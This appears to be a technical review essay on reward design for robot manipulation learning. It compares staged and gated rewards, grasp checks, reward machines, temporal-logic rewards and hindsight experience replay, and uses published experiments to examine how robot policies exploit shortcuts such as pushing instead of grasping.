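- *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), which trains robot hands to grasp with controlled force, warns that policies often exploit unrealistic physics in the simulator, typically friction, and then fail on hardware. Its remedy is to train the hand by having it catch objects, which avoids contact before the grasp. This is a plausible reason to distrust a push learned in simulation, but the warning comes without a measured comparison.

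RoboTwin 2.0 varied the clutter, lighting, background and table height from scene to scene when testing the can-pushing policy. The policy succeeded 61.2% of the time across these scenes, so as a whole it can cope with some clutter. The tests did not vary friction, and nobody has reported whether the robot pushed less, or failed more often when it pushed, in the more cluttered scenes.

Li, Zuo and colleagues also tested policies on two real arms, with 50 trials per task, after training them only in simulation. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 38% to 70% at stacking bowls, from 2% to 10% at placing a cup, from 0% to 14% at picking up a bottle and from 30% to 60% at ringing a bell. Their text lists handing over a block instead of placing a cup. The results don't include the can and A-beside-B tasks, so they don't show whether pushcut works outside the simulator.

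The drawer is the closest thing to evidence that it might not. For use on a real robot, Yin and colleagues trained camera-only policies to imitate 80,000 simulated attempts by the original policies.

| Success rate | Peg | Table leg | Drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera-based policy, in simulation | 55.5% | 43.7% | 84.0% |
| Camera-based policy, on the real robot | 85.4% | 56.4% | 15.4% |
| The same, on the first try | 22.0% | 43.6% | 5.8% |

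The drawer, which the robot flips and pushes, had the best results in simulation and by far the worst on the real robot. Flipping and pushing may depend more on exact friction and contact than holding an object does, which would explain the difference. The percentages are consistent with about 40 to 55 real attempts per task, so chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a drop.

But the three tasks differ in more than the route. A drawer is larger than a peg and fits into a different kind of opening. The policies for the peg and the leg did better on the real robot than in simulation, which suggests that the simulated test was harder in some respects, so the gap between simulated and real results is a poor measure of how hardware affects a policy. Yin and colleagues also do not say how the robot handled the drawer in the real trials. A fair test would need a second policy that grasps the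 same drawer.

In simulation, the OmniReset policies were barely affected when forces of different strengths disturbed the starting state, while the methods that had learned from demonstrations soon began to fail. This counts against the idea that policies need demonstrations to be robust. However, the test compares training methods, and a policy that has practised from thousands of unusual positions should be good at recovering from new ones.

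Pushing can work on real hardware. Zhou and Held trained their final policy on a gradually widening range of object sizes, densities and friction, then ran it on a real arm without further training. It succeeded in 78% of attempts on objects that varied in size, density, friction and shape. So a policy that relies on sliding and tipping can cope with varied physics if its training includes some of that variation. It still relies on the wall, and the simulated robot never succeeded without it.

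The evidence from Mao and colleagues is weaker. In the real-robot trials, which they present as proof that the learned skills do not exploit quirks of the simulator, the robot replayed movements recorded in simulation because the cameras had trouble locating the object. They give no success rate. The replays show that pushing a box to the edge and tipping it against the robot's base are physically possible, but not how the policy would respond if the box slipped.

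Zhang and colleagues compared two routes on the same real objects, although both involve pushing first and grasping afterwards. They used 13 everyday objects, with 15 attempts at each. Pushing to the table edge succeeded in about 79% of attempts overall, and in 67% to 93% depending on the object. Pushing against a wall, with a simpler method that always pushed along the object's centre, succeeded in about 22% overall. It never worked on six of the objects, and Zhang and colleagues attribute its failures to sloping or hard, flat sides. The wall worked better for one object, succeeding in 87% of attempts against 73% at the edge. At the edge, the robot sometimes pushed too far and the object fell on the floor.

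## What strict order prevents and what it costs

A robot that can skip the grasp may find a useful way to push the object, but it may also move to the goal with an empty gripper. In *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) present STDR, a reward that discourages moving to the goal empty-handed, and test what happens without this safeguard. STDR's list of stages and its test for a grasp both come from videos, so nobody has to write stage indicators by hand.

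### A grasp check learned from videos

For each simulated task, Yang and colleagues start with 30 demonstrations. A vision-language model receives a description of the task and evenly spaced frames from a video, then divides the video into numbered stages with no gaps between them. The researchers set K, the number of stages, to a typical count across several videos.

They use these labels to train one network to estimate the current stage k, counted from 0, from the latest few camera frames. Another network estimates p, the progress within that stage, on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward at each time step is

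reward = 1 if the task has succeeded, and otherwise k/K + p/K

In a four-stage task, the robot earns up to 0.25 while approaching the object, 0.25 to 0.5 while grasping it, 0.5 to 0.75 while moving it, and 0.75 to 1 while placing it.

The gripper often fills only a small part of the image, so the stage network can fail to detect whether the gripper is holding anything. Yang and colleagues therefore add a small network that predicts from the image whether the grasp is stable. The estimated stage cannot advance beyond grasping until this network detects a stable grasp. This gate works like those in hand-written rewards, but it uses a learned prediction instead of the simulator's contact data.

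As a further safeguard, STDR resets the stage to 0 when a scene looks unfamiliar. It detects this with a network that learns to reconstruct the demonstration images and makes large errors on unusual ones. The progress estimate also drops to 0 when the view differs too much from the demonstrations.

STDR's success override gives the full reward of 1 once the task succeeds, regardless of these checks. A slide that meets the success predicate therefore earns the full reward, as in PickCube.

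### Moving on without the object

Yang and colleagues removed the grasp check in Pick-Place and Coffee-Push, two tasks from Meta-World, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks. In Coffee-Push, the robot moves a mug to a coffee machine. Without the check, the estimated stage depended only on where things were and advanced before the robot had secured the object, which the researchers call "stage leakage". The arm then often moved to the target without the object or dropped it on the way.

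The four-stage example shows why training would encourage the robot to move an empty gripper to the target. Once the estimated stage changes from grasp to move, the robot earns at least 0.5 with an empty gripper, and up to 0.75 as it nears the target. With the check in place, it can never earn more than 0.5 without the object. Moving the empty gripper is an exploit because it raises the reward without moving the object. It is less clear whether the dropped objects also reflect an exploit. A loose grip was enough to advance the stage, so the robot had less reason to improve it, but the robot may also have been bad at gripping.

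The evidence is a set of learning curves averaged over four training runs. Yang and colleagues do not count how often the gripper was empty, so it is hard to say how much of the difference came from empty trips and how much from drops.

In two other tasks, opening a window and pressing a button, replacing the stages with a single progress estimate for the whole task noticeably reduced final success. Keeping the stages but removing the progress estimate within each one made the robot learn more slowly and less consistently. Stages therefore seem to help even in tasks where an empty gripper is not the main risk.

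Yang and colleagues scored recorded videos of a real arm but did not train a policy on it. STDR gave low rewards to failures such as a dropped object, while two earlier rewards, which have no stages and score each image by its similarity to a goal, kept giving positive feedback. The failure videos were individual examples, so they don't show how often this difference occurs.

### The earbud case that stayed shut

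A robot can also skip stages when it earns nothing by doing so. *FlowDPG* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from real hardware, in which two robot arms assemble a set of AirPods in eight stages: grasp the case, open it, grasp the right earbud, insert it, grasp the left earbud, insert it, close the case and put it down in a target area. The policy first learns from human demonstrations, then improves through training with a critic, a network that estimates how much future reward an action will bring.

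The reward for each short sequence of actions has three terms:

reward = increase in estimated progress + bonus if the estimated stage has advanced + final reward for success

A separate network, trained on examples with stage labels, estimates the stage and progress from camera images. No term in the reward requires the robot to complete earlier stages first. The bonus is the same size for any advance, even one that skips several stages, so a robot that does this misses the bonuses in between but can still earn the next one.

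Shi and colleagues removed terms from this reward and recorded how many episodes had completed every stage up to a given point.

| Reward | Case opened | Right earbud inserted | Left earbud inserted | Case put down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 96% | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| No progress term | 96% | 88% | 84% | 80% |
| No stage bonus | 96% | 88% | 80% | 76% |
| Final reward only | 80% | 72% | 64% | 60% |

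When trained with only the final reward, the robot often skipped the earbuds and went straight to putting down the case. It finished the whole task in 60% of episodes, compared with 64% for the policy that had only imitated demonstrations.

All these percentages are multiples of 4, which fits 25 episodes per version. The gaps between 60% and 64% and between 76% and 80% would then be one episode each, and the gap between 60% and 92% would be eight. If the two versions were equally good, a difference of eight episodes or more would arise in only about 2% of such comparisons. Skipping the whole earbud sequence accounts for at most about half of the ten failures, because five occurred at the opening of the case and the other five were spread over later stages.

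Shi and colleagues attribute the skip to the gripper holding a closed case at two similar moments, before opening it and after inserting the earbuds and closing it again. With only a final reward, the critic has no way to distinguish these moments until the episode ends.

This can mislead the critic. As an invented example, suppose success is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.99 per step. Holding the full, closed case ten steps before the end is then worth about 0.90, and holding the empty, closed case a hundred steps before the end is worth about 0.37. A critic that cannot tell the two views apart will assign both about 0.64. It will also give a high value to putting the case down in both, because in the demonstrations this movement came just before the reward. Training then makes the robot more likely to put the case down at the start.

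The skip was therefore a learning error, because success required both earbuds to be in the case and a robot that put down an unopened case did not earn the final reward. Strict gating would not have corrected the error, since the final reward already excluded the skip. The robot needed a signal that distinguished the two moments, and the progress term and the stage bonus apparently provided it. This explanation is plausible, but Shi and colleagues do not report what the critic trained on the final reward alone estimated at each moment. The robot might also have been able to tell the moments apart by whether earbuds were still on the tray.

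The staged reward does not account for the whole improvement either. Seven other training methods reached 68% to 80% with the same reward and demonstrations and no further practice on the robot. FlowDPG reached 88% under those conditions and 92% after practice.

The stage bonus has its own weakness, because it rewards each advance but subtracts nothing when the robot goes back. A robot that repeatedly closed and opened the case could in principle collect the bonus each time, while its gains and losses in progress roughly cancelled out. The researchers do not report such behaviour.

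### Stage order in a vision-language-action model

Xu and colleagues enforce a strict stage order because, they argue, each stage of a robot's movement depends on the one before, whereas sentences in a description can often be reordered without changing its meaning. They therefore use a separate measure of progress for each stage.

They tested two underlying VLAs, OpenVLA and π0.5. On four ManiSkill tasks, adding stage rewards to reinforcement learning raised average success from 70.5% to 93.4% with OpenVLA and from 80.1% to 86.7% with π0.5, although π0.5's success at pulling a cube fell from 93.3% to 92.7%. On four pick-and-place tasks in another simulator, SimplerEnv, the average rose from 92.5% to 94.6% with OpenVLA and from 79.6% to 84.5% with π0.5.

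However, the method enforces the order less than the argument suggests. The shaping reward is potential-based, and the potential in each stage is

Φ = σ(1 − d/d_max), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

In the Grasp stage, d is the distance from the gripper to the object. In the Transport stage, which begins once the robot has lifted the object slightly, d is the distance from the object to the goal, and d_max is that distance at the start of the episode. A firm grasp gives a potential of σ(1) ≈ 0.73. When the robot enters Transport, the potential drops to about σ(0) = 0.5. At a discount factor of 0.99, the shaping reward for that step is 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.73 ≈ −0.24, so by these formulas the robot loses reward when it advances.

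This loss does not change which route is best if the potential is zero at the end, as with any potential-based shaping. The stage order only determines which distance the reward is based on at each moment.

The grasp rates also suggest that preventing skipped grasps did not cause the improvement. When π0.5 put a spoon on a towel, it grasped the spoon in 98.3% of attempts without the stage rewards and 98.7% with them. Success rose from 82.7% to 90.7%, so nearly all of the gain came after the grasp.

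Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they switched off the rewards for one stage at a time in cube stacking and in standing a peg upright. Removing the rewards for reaching or grasping reduced success only moderately, which the researchers attribute to later corrections by the robot. Removing them for the last stage, placing the cube or turning the peg upright, reduced success by more than 20%.

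A second version of their method has a stricter gate. It learns by comparing pairs of recorded attempts stage by stage, and it compares a stage only if the previous one succeeded. The policy would therefore learn nothing about transport from an attempt that slid the object without lifting it. With OpenVLA, this version averaged 51.6% on the SimplerEnv tasks, compared with 43.9% for a method that compares whole attempts. The stricter version also penalizes imprecise movement within each stage, so the gate may not be responsible for the gain.

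Xu and colleagues did not train a policy with the same progress measures but no required order, so their experiments do not show whether enforcing the order adds any benefit. The experiments do support giving guidance in each stage, especially the last.

### Stages that can change places

Some stages must follow others. The AirPods case must be open before an earbud can go in, but the right earbud need not go in before the left, even though the list of stages puts it first. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits tasks with a mostly consistent sequence and adapts less well to tasks whose stages can be reordered.

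Suppose STDR scored the AirPods task, and all the demonstrations inserted the right earbud first. A robot that has opened the case and inserted the right earbud has completed four of eight stages, so its reward is 4/8 = 0.5. A robot that has opened the case and inserted only the left earbud has made the same amount of progress. If the stage network classifies the right earbud as still to be grasped, it assigns stage 2 and a reward of about 0.25. If the reconstruction network flags the scene as unfamiliar, the stage resets to 0 and the reward can fall to zero.

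Demonstrations in both orders might solve this case, because the stage network could learn that inserting either earbud counts as the same amount of progress. But the number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of objects. Five objects that the robot can pack in any order allow 120 sequences, too many for 30 videos to show.

An evaluation can impose an order or a method too. Shi and colleagues also trained robot arms to cook scrambled eggs, a task with 14 stages. They awarded up to three points for each stage. The stages include picking up a fork, whisking the eggs with it and putting it back, and later picking up a spatula. A robot that whisked the eggs well with the spatula would lose the six points for fetching and returning the fork, about 14% of the total, even if the eggs were just as good.

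A completed stage can also be undone. In the AirPods task, experimenters put a grasped case or earbud back on the tray, or reversed the lid after the robot had opened or closed it. The policy recovered in 78% and 82% of these trials before practising on the robot, and in 92% and 94% afterwards, with 50 trials for each figure. Shi and colleagues explain that the altered scene resembles the start of the stage the robot has to repeat. A reward that estimates the stage from the current scene can return to that earlier stage, which a one-way counter such as the one in WalkPickTurn cannot do. The researchers did not compare rewards in these trials, so the recovery may be due more to the policy than to how the reward tracks stages.

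### When the check is wrong

A grasp check can wrongly accept an empty gripper, which brings back the leakage, or miss a good grasp and withhold reward the robot should have received. In the four-stage STDR example, a robot whose grasp goes undetected receives at most 0.5 while it carries the object, no more than it would for holding the object still. Missing the grasp slows learning because the reward doesn't guide the carry. It doesn't rule out the right behaviour, because the success override still sets the reward to 1 if the robot reaches the goal.

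STDR's results on three ManiSkill tasks are consistent with such a problem, though they don't prove it. The table shows success rates for policies trained with each reward.

| Task | STDR | ManiSkill's hand-written reward | Success signal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| PullCube | 95.9% | 95.5% | 0% |
| PushCube | 94.3% | 93.1% | 0% |
| PickCube | 63.2% | 96.1% | 1.0% |

STDR matches the hand-written reward on the two tasks that need no grasp but does much worse on PickCube, which normally needs one. The hand-written reward uses contacts and positions from the simulator, whereas STDR has to infer them from images. The grasp check may have missed good grasps, but PickCube's target is also usually in mid-air, which may make progress harder to judge from an image. Yang and colleagues do not report how often the check was wrong.

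Under strict gating, the robot loses the final reward whenever the gate fails to detect a good grasp. In the earlier invented example with a discount factor of 0.99, pushing was worth 0.602 and carrying 0.520 before any gate. If a strict gate misses 20% of good grasps, carrying is worth 0.416. Pushing is worth 0.602 multiplied by the share of pushes that the gate wrongly counts as carries. Pushing would become the better route only if that share exceeded about 69%, so carrying remains better even when the gate makes many random errors.

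Errors that the robot can learn to cause are more dangerous. If some finger position always makes the check report a grasp, the robot can learn to adopt it before each push. Pushing is then worth nearly 0.602 again, even if the check was wrong only 1% of the time on the recordings used to test it. A low average error rate therefore gives little protection if training can steer the robot towards the cases where the check fails.

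Detection errors also accumulate across stages. If each of eight checks independently fails to detect 5% of correctly completed stages, strict gating withholds the final reward from about a third of flawless attempts. With 14 checks, it withholds the reward from about half. In a long task, each added check needs to prevent enough bad behaviour to justify the good attempts it rejects.

STDR's safeguard against unfamiliar scenes has a different drawback. It measures how much a scene differs from the demonstrations, and a good new route can differ as much as an exploit does. If no demonstration contains a push and STDR treats every step of one as unfamiliar, a robot that starts to push the cube earns no reward until it succeeds.

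Adding STDR's reward can change the preferred route even though success is worth the same either way. In the undiscounted 100-step version of the invented example, pushing was worth 54 and carrying 38. If STDR's reward rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the 60 steps of a carry, it adds about 30. Carrying is then worth 68 and pushing still 54, although no rule forbids the push. That helps a designer who needs the cube carried, but otherwise the robot gives up the faster route.

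### Slides labelled as collisions

A learned reward can also contain examples that treat sliding as a mistake. *DenseReward* (Fang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a vision-language model to score a robot's progress from an instruction and recent images. The prompt tells the model that a task usually involves reaching, grasping, lifting, moving and placing, in that order, with an optional return to a resting position.

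Of the roughly 27,000 training episodes, about 12,500 come from a simulation that generates successes and failures automatically. An episode counts as a success only if the robot grasps the object and then lifts it above the table. If the robot does not lift the object but displaces it or hits something in the scene, the episode is a "collision", and its score rises until the collision and then falls. A robot that slid the object neatly to its goal would therefore fit the description of a collision, not a success.

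These rules suit data meant to teach the model what failed grasps and collisions look like. Fang and colleagues found that leaving failures out of the training data increased the model's average error from 0.081 to 0.131 on a scale from 0 to 1. But they did not test how the model scores a deliberate push. The remaining episodes come from other simulators and real robots and may include some pushes, so the model won't necessarily treat every slide as a failure.

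When used for reward shaping, the model raised success on two real-world tasks, from 60% to 80% for stacking cups and from 40% to 70% for putting a ball in a basket. Each figure comes from ten trials, so the gains are two and three successes, and grasping is the natural approach to both tasks. In simulation, Fang and colleagues kept the ordinary success reward and scaled the model's scores to add up to at most about 1 per episode. Sliding an object instead of grasping it would still earn the success reward if it met the success predicate, but it might earn less shaping reward. The assumption about order is also harder to find here than in a hand-written gate, because it is in the rules used to sort the training data.

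### A grasp check in a push task

Yang and colleagues say they enable the grasp check only for tasks that require grasping. Yet one of the two tasks they tested without the check is Coffee-Push, whose name describes a push. Either the robot needs to grasp to do this task well, or the check requires a grasp when a push would be enough.

Tasks called "push" differ in whether the robot can grasp the object. Every Meta-World task, including those called push, has the same four controls, three for moving the hand and one for the gripper, according to the documentation of EnvPool, a library that runs these environments. A robot can therefore complete a "push" by grasping the mug and dragging or carrying it. Farama Foundation's *Push* describes a different simulated task, in which a robot pushes a block across a table with its gripper locked shut. A grasp check would always fail in that task, so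 a gate based on it would withhold all later shaping from a robot that did the task perfectly.

Descriptions of pulling tasks can be just as imprecise. Xu and colleagues describe the robot in PullCube as grasping one side of the cube and dragging it, but they list only Reach, Pull and Goal as the stages for pulling. ManiSkill's own reward for that task does not check for a grasp.

The demonstrations may explain the check in Coffee-Push. Yang and colleagues recorded their Meta-World videos with the official scripts that solve each task. If the Coffee-Push script closes the gripper around the mug, the videos show a grasping stage, and the check requires the robot to use the script's method. A script that only nudged the mug would have led to different stages.

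Meta-World's hand-written rewards may also favour grasping in push tasks, but any such claim has to specify the version of the benchmark. *Meta-World+* (2025), which presents a revised edition, reports that many undocumented changes since the benchmark's introduction have made it hard to compare algorithms fairly. A policy that learned to grip the mug under one version is therefore weak evidence about what another version encourages.

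The Coffee-Push experiment does not show that a grasp is necessary. Removing the grasp check let the reward advance without a secure hold on the mug, but the experiment did not test a push-specific check in its place. The grasp check may have helped because it confirmed that the gripper was moving the mug at all. A further experiment could test this by requiring only contact between the gripper and the mug, like the fingertip condition for the humanoid's refrigerator door. If the robot learned equally well, the grasp requirement would be unnecessary in that task.

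## Rewards that accept more than one route

A designer who wants some control over the route without fixing the order can use the reward to list the acceptable routes, restrict how the robot moves, or give each stage a changing weight. The designer can also alter the task so that only a grasp will work.

### A reward machine with two branches

The stage counter in WalkPickTurn is a simple reward machine. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define a reward machine by its states and the rules for moving between them. At each time step, the program checks which events on a list have occurred, such as the gripper lifting the cube. These events and the machine's current state determine its next state and the reward.

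A reward machine can have branches. In an example from Toro Icarte and colleagues, an agent in a grid of offices must deliver coffee and mail. It can fetch either first, because the machine has a path for each order, and both paths lead to a state where the agent has both items.

The cube task could have a branch for grasping and another for pushing:

| Current state | Event | Next state | Reward |
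|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The gripper lifts the cube 3 cm | Carrying | 0 |
| Start | The fingers push the cube 1 cm without gripping it | Pushing | 0 |
| Pushing | The gripper lifts the cube 3 cm | Carrying | 0 |
| Carrying | The gripper lets go outside the circle | Start | 0 |
| Carrying | The cube is at rest in the circle and the fingers are clear | Done | 1 |
| Pushing | The cube is at rest in the circle and the fingers are clear | Done | 1 |

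To restore strict order, the designer deletes the three rows that mention Pushing. Sliding the cube then leaves the machine in Start and earns no reward. Pinching the cube, letting go and sliding it into the circle also earns no reward, because letting go outside the circle returns the machine to Start. The robot could still lift the cube, lower it and drag it into the circle without letting go, since no event in the table detects the lowering.

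In the earlier invented example, if both branches give equal rewards, the robot still pushes the cube at a discount factor of 0.99, because pushing returns 0.602 and carrying returns 0.520. But the designer can now set the two rewards separately. Any push reward below about 0.86 makes carrying the better route for the cube. With a push reward of 0.8, for example, pushing returns only 0.482. The robot would still get that return for pushing the playing card, which it cannot pick up directly, whereas strict gating would give it nothing.

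The robot may get around this difference in reward by pushing the cube to the edge of the circle and lifting it only for the last few centimetres. The machine then ends in Carrying and gives the full reward of 1. If the robot finishes at step 50 with probability 0.90, this route is worth 0.545, more than carrying the cube all the way. Deleting the row that leads from Pushing to Carrying would prevent this, but it would also reduce the reward for a robot that slides the card to the table's edge to grasp it.

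Because the learning program has access to the reward machine's rules, it can reuse experience. For every movement, Toro Icarte and colleagues calculate what the reward and next state would have been from each of the reward machine's states, and train on all the results. An agent that wanders into the office without coffee also learns how to get there once it has some. They also tried training a separate routine for each transition. This method learns quickly but has the flaw that Dietterich described with the two doors, because the agent always goes to the nearest coffee machine.

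### Finding the routes automatically

A designer who writes a reward machine by hand may forget a route. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) uses a planning program instead. The program receives a list of possible steps, each with its preconditions and effects, and finds every plan that reaches the goal. A single reward machine then contains all these plans. In the paper's example, an agent can build a bridge from wood and iron in a factory or from wood and grass in a toolshed, and can gather the two materials in either order.

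Varricchione and colleagues prove that the best policy under this machine earns at least as much reward as the best policy under a machine built from any single plan, because any behaviour that completes a single-plan machine also completes the wider one. In a grid world with ten maps for each of three tasks, agents with the wider machine ended with higher rewards but took longer to learn. From one starting position, an agent that had to fetch either gold or a gem needed 60 steps with the wider machine. An agent limited to the rope-bridge plan needed 63, and one limited to the iron-bridge plan had not learned the task after 10 million training steps.

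This approach handles the interchangeable stages that cause trouble for STDR, but its machine can become large. The machine stores the whole sequence of completed steps, so packing five objects in any order would take 207 states, while a machine that recorded only which objects were packed would need 32. The planner is also limited to the steps on its list, so it cannot produce a push branch if the list includes grasping, lifting and placing but not pushing.

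In *Reward Machines for Vision-Based Robotic Manipulation*, Camacho, Varley and colleagues (2021) build a reward machine from demonstrations. Hard-coded detectors check features of each scene, such as whether a block is in the gripper or in its bin. Each combination of features that occurs in a demonstration becomes a state, and they link two states if one directly follows the other. A state's potential is γⁿ, where n is the fewest transitions from that state to the goal. The reward has the usual potential-based form, except that the potential stays at 1 at the goal instead of dropping to zero. This remaining potential replaces an outcome reward.

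In the main test, a simulated arm had to put three coloured blocks into matching bins. A policy given both this reward and the machine's current state as input learned the task in about 2,000 training steps. With the reward alone it needed about 10,000, and with the state alone it never learned to do the task well. The arm could only pick or place at a chosen point, so the test allowed different block orders but no route that skipped grasping.

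Applied to the cube, this machine would reward skipping the grasp more than performing it. Suppose its states are "on the table", "in the gripper" and "in the circle", and the discount factor is 0.7, as in one of Camacho and colleagues' examples. The potentials are then 0.49, 0.7 and 1. Picking up the cube earns 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.49 = 0, and placing it earns 0.7 × 1 − 0.7 = 0. If the robot slides the cube into the circle instead, the machine jumps from the first state to the last, and the robot earns 0.7 × 1 − 0.49 = 0.21. This jump is possible even though no demonstration links the two states, because the machine's state depends only on what the detectors currently find. A designer who needs the grasp would have to add a record of whether it happened.

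### Writing the order as a formula

Temporal logic lets a designer write requirements about time as a formula, using operators such as "eventually", "always", "then" and "until". In *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, Li, Vasile and Belta (2016) turn such formulas into rewards. Each basic condition gets a margin that is positive if the condition holds and negative if it does not. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger. "Eventually" takes the largest margin over the episode, and "always" takes the smallest.

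For the cube, let the lift margin be the height of the cube's underside minus 3 cm, and the place margin 5 cm minus the distance from the cube to the circle's centre. The score for "lift, then place" is

score = max over t of min(place margin at t, largest lift margin before t)

Suppose the cube ends up 3 cm from the centre, which gives a place margin of 2. If the robot carried it at a height of 10 cm, the largest lift margin is 7 and the score is 2, so the robot has met the requirement. If the robot slid it, the lift margin never rises above −3, so the score is −3. The robot can raise this score only by lifting the cube, not by centring it more exactly. Under the formula "eventually place", both routes score 2.

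A formula can also fix only part of the order. For the AirPods task, a designer could require "case open, then right earbud in" and "case open, then left earbud in", which lets the robot insert the earbuds in either order.

Li, Vasile and Belta tested the method on a real Baxter robot that had to put a slice of bread into a toaster. Their formula requires the arm to reach the slot eventually and never hit the table or toaster. The gripper must stay closed until the arm reaches the slot, and open afterwards. After 800 training attempts, the robot succeeded in all ten test trials. A robot trained on a hand-written reward with tuned weights did not learn when to open the gripper. The formula does not track the bread, however, so a robot that dropped the slice on the way could still earn the full score.

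Units also matter because "and" takes the smaller margin, so a condition measured in large numbers may rarely affect the score while another dominates it. Li, Vasile and Belta rescaled the margins by hand. The score also depends on the whole episode, so in their experiments the robot received it only at the end.

More recent work tries to learn such rules instead of writing them out. *RoboLongR* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) learns a reward that depends on the history of an episode, because a scene can look almost finished even though an earlier step is missing. The method corrects the reward if the robot repeatedly fails in attempts that the reward scored highly. It averaged 31.8% success on 18 long tasks outside the reward's pretraining data, 9.2 percentage points more than the best alternative. That average doesn't show whether the reward would accept a valid order missing from its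 demonstrations.

*Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees* (2026) uses behaviour trees, which arrange a task as conditions and branches. In one of its tasks, a simulated arm can choose between two targets for a block. The closed gripper has a 5% chance of opening at each step, so it would open at least once in about 64% of 20-step carries. A reward for this task has to guide the robot back to grasping after a drop. Action masking removes some of the robot's available actions, which is stricter than a gate because the robot cannot even try them.

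### Rewarding the reason for a stage

Designers often require a grasp to achieve something else, such as keeping the cube from scratching the table or knocking over a glass. They can put that underlying requirement in the reward and leave out the grasp. One of Toro Icarte and colleagues' reward machines applies the same idea to an office with fragile decorations. The episode ends without a reward if the agent steps on a decoration, but the agent may take any path around them.

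The table lists some possible conditions for the cube task, with illustrative thresholds. The program would check each condition at every time step, along with the ordinary success predicate.

| Condition | Shortcuts it removes | Shortcuts it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| No contact force above 5 newtons | Hard shoves, pressing the cube into the table | Gentle slides |
| The cube stays 3 cm above the table, except near its starting point and inside the circle | Slides, including those that follow a brief pinch | Tosses, carrying the cube on the back of the hand |
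| Nothing touches a neighbouring object | Slides through clutter | Slides along a clear path |
| The cube never moves faster than 0.5 m/s | Flicks and fast tosses | Gentle slides, carrying the cube on the back of the hand |

A force limit is a poor way to require a grasp. If the cube weighs 100 g and its friction coefficient with the table is 0.3, a push of about 0.3 newtons will slide it. To lift it between two fingers with a friction coefficient of 0.5, each finger has to press with about 1 newton. A limit low enough to prevent the slide would therefore also prevent the grasp. The limit makes sense if the cube is fragile, but then a gentle slide may be the better route.

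The clearance condition rules out sliding and requires no grasp detector. It also permits methods the designer may not have considered, such as scooping up the cube. If the cube only has to clear a rim, the designer can apply the condition just at the rim and let the robot slide the cube the rest of the way.

Conditions like these can make learning harder if an early mistake ends the episode. Li, Vasile and Belta let the simulated arm pass through obstacles during training but penalised it for doing so. They report that this worked better than ending the episode on contact. For the toast task, they removed the real toaster during training and penalised the arm according to how far it entered the space where the toaster would stand.

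The designer also has to know why the stage is there. A robot can meet a clearance condition by tossing the cube, which keeps it off the table but might break it if it is made of glass.

### Making the grasp physically necessary

Changing the task can remove the need for a grasp term in the reward. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to move a box to a target, with a reward of 0 when the box was there and −1 otherwise. In the pick-and-place task, they put the targets 10 to 45 cm in the air so that the robot would have to grasp the box. In the pushing task, they locked the fingers to prevent grasping.

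Because the reward is sparse, the method also learns from failed attempts. It stores each attempt with the original target and again with a position the box reached as the target, so an attempt that missed becomes a successful example for a different target. With this method, the arm learned pushing, sliding and pick-and-place almost perfectly. Rewards based on the distance between the box and the target failed on all three tasks, and in some runs the arm learned not to touch the box.

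Putting targets in the air made grasping necessary but did not help the robot discover how to do it. Andrychowicz and colleagues could not train pick-and-place until they began half of the training episodes with the box in the gripper. They later found that these starts were unnecessary if some targets were in the air and others on the table. They don't explain why, but a likely reason is that an untrained arm often nudges the box and seldom lifts it, so targets on the table give it some early successes. *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which presents public versions of these tasks, uses the mixed targets and no longer starts episodes from a grasp.

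When some targets are in the air and others are on the table, however, the robot can again succeed on the table targets by pushing. If half the targets were on the table, a robot that never learned to grasp could succeed in up to 50% of episodes. Separate success rates for table and air targets would reveal that it hadn't learned to grasp. A designer who wants a grasp even for table targets would need another condition.

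An obstacle on the table is an alternative to a raised target. *Learning and reusing primitive behaviours to improve Hindsight Experience Replay sample efficiency* (2023) includes such a task, with the intermediate objective of picking up the block and moving it above the obstacle. For the cube, a low rim around the circle might not be enough, because the robot could push near the top of the cube and tip it over the rim. Blocking one route can also lead the robot to another, as the walls around Mao and colleagues' table did.

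Success tolerances can also undo a change in geometry. Andrychowicz and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if the box ended within 7 cm of the target. If they measured target heights from the tabletop, the centre of their 5 cm box was at least 7.5 cm below every target when the box lay flat on the table, so a box that was never lifted could have come within 0.5 cm of counting as a success.

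The robot learns the altered task, which may differ from the real one. A robot trained only on targets in the air never practises setting the box down. A robot trained only on tables with a high rim may still lift the cube on tables without one. This is slower, but may be acceptable if the robot will encounter both kinds of table.

### Changing the weights of the stages

The remaining approach keeps a list of stages but lets the robot earn rewards for later stages early. In *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum*, An, De Vincenti and colleagues (2025) used it to train one-armed, four-legged robots. A single robot or a pair had to grasp a box by its handles, carry it to a target area and release it.

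The training program tracks seven stages, from approaching the box to releasing it. Each stage has its own rewards, and their weights change from one episode to the next:

- If the last episode ended in a given stage, the weights of that stage's rewards are multiplied by a constant K, up to a maximum.
- All other stage weights are divided by K, down to a minimum above zero.

Suppose K is 2 and the lifting reward has a weight between 1 and 100. When episodes keep ending after the grasp but before the lift, the weight doubles each time until it reaches 100. Once the robot usually gets further, the weight falls again and training focuses on the next difficulty.

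No weight falls to zero, so a robot that is still lifting the box also earns a little for bringing it closer to the target. An and colleagues report that the robots learned to approach the target while lifting. If the reward gave no credit for carrying until the lift was complete, the robots would have no incentive to do this.

This flexibility applies only to the rewards. An and colleagues strictly enforce forward progress through the stages because, they say, robots otherwise tend to take shortcuts such as kicking the box to its destination. As printed, the reward for distance to the target has no stage condition, so a robot that kicked the box could still earn that reward. But the robot's episodes would keep ending in an early stage, which would push the reward's weight towards the minimum. The researchers do not report how often robots kicked the box when the order was not enforced.

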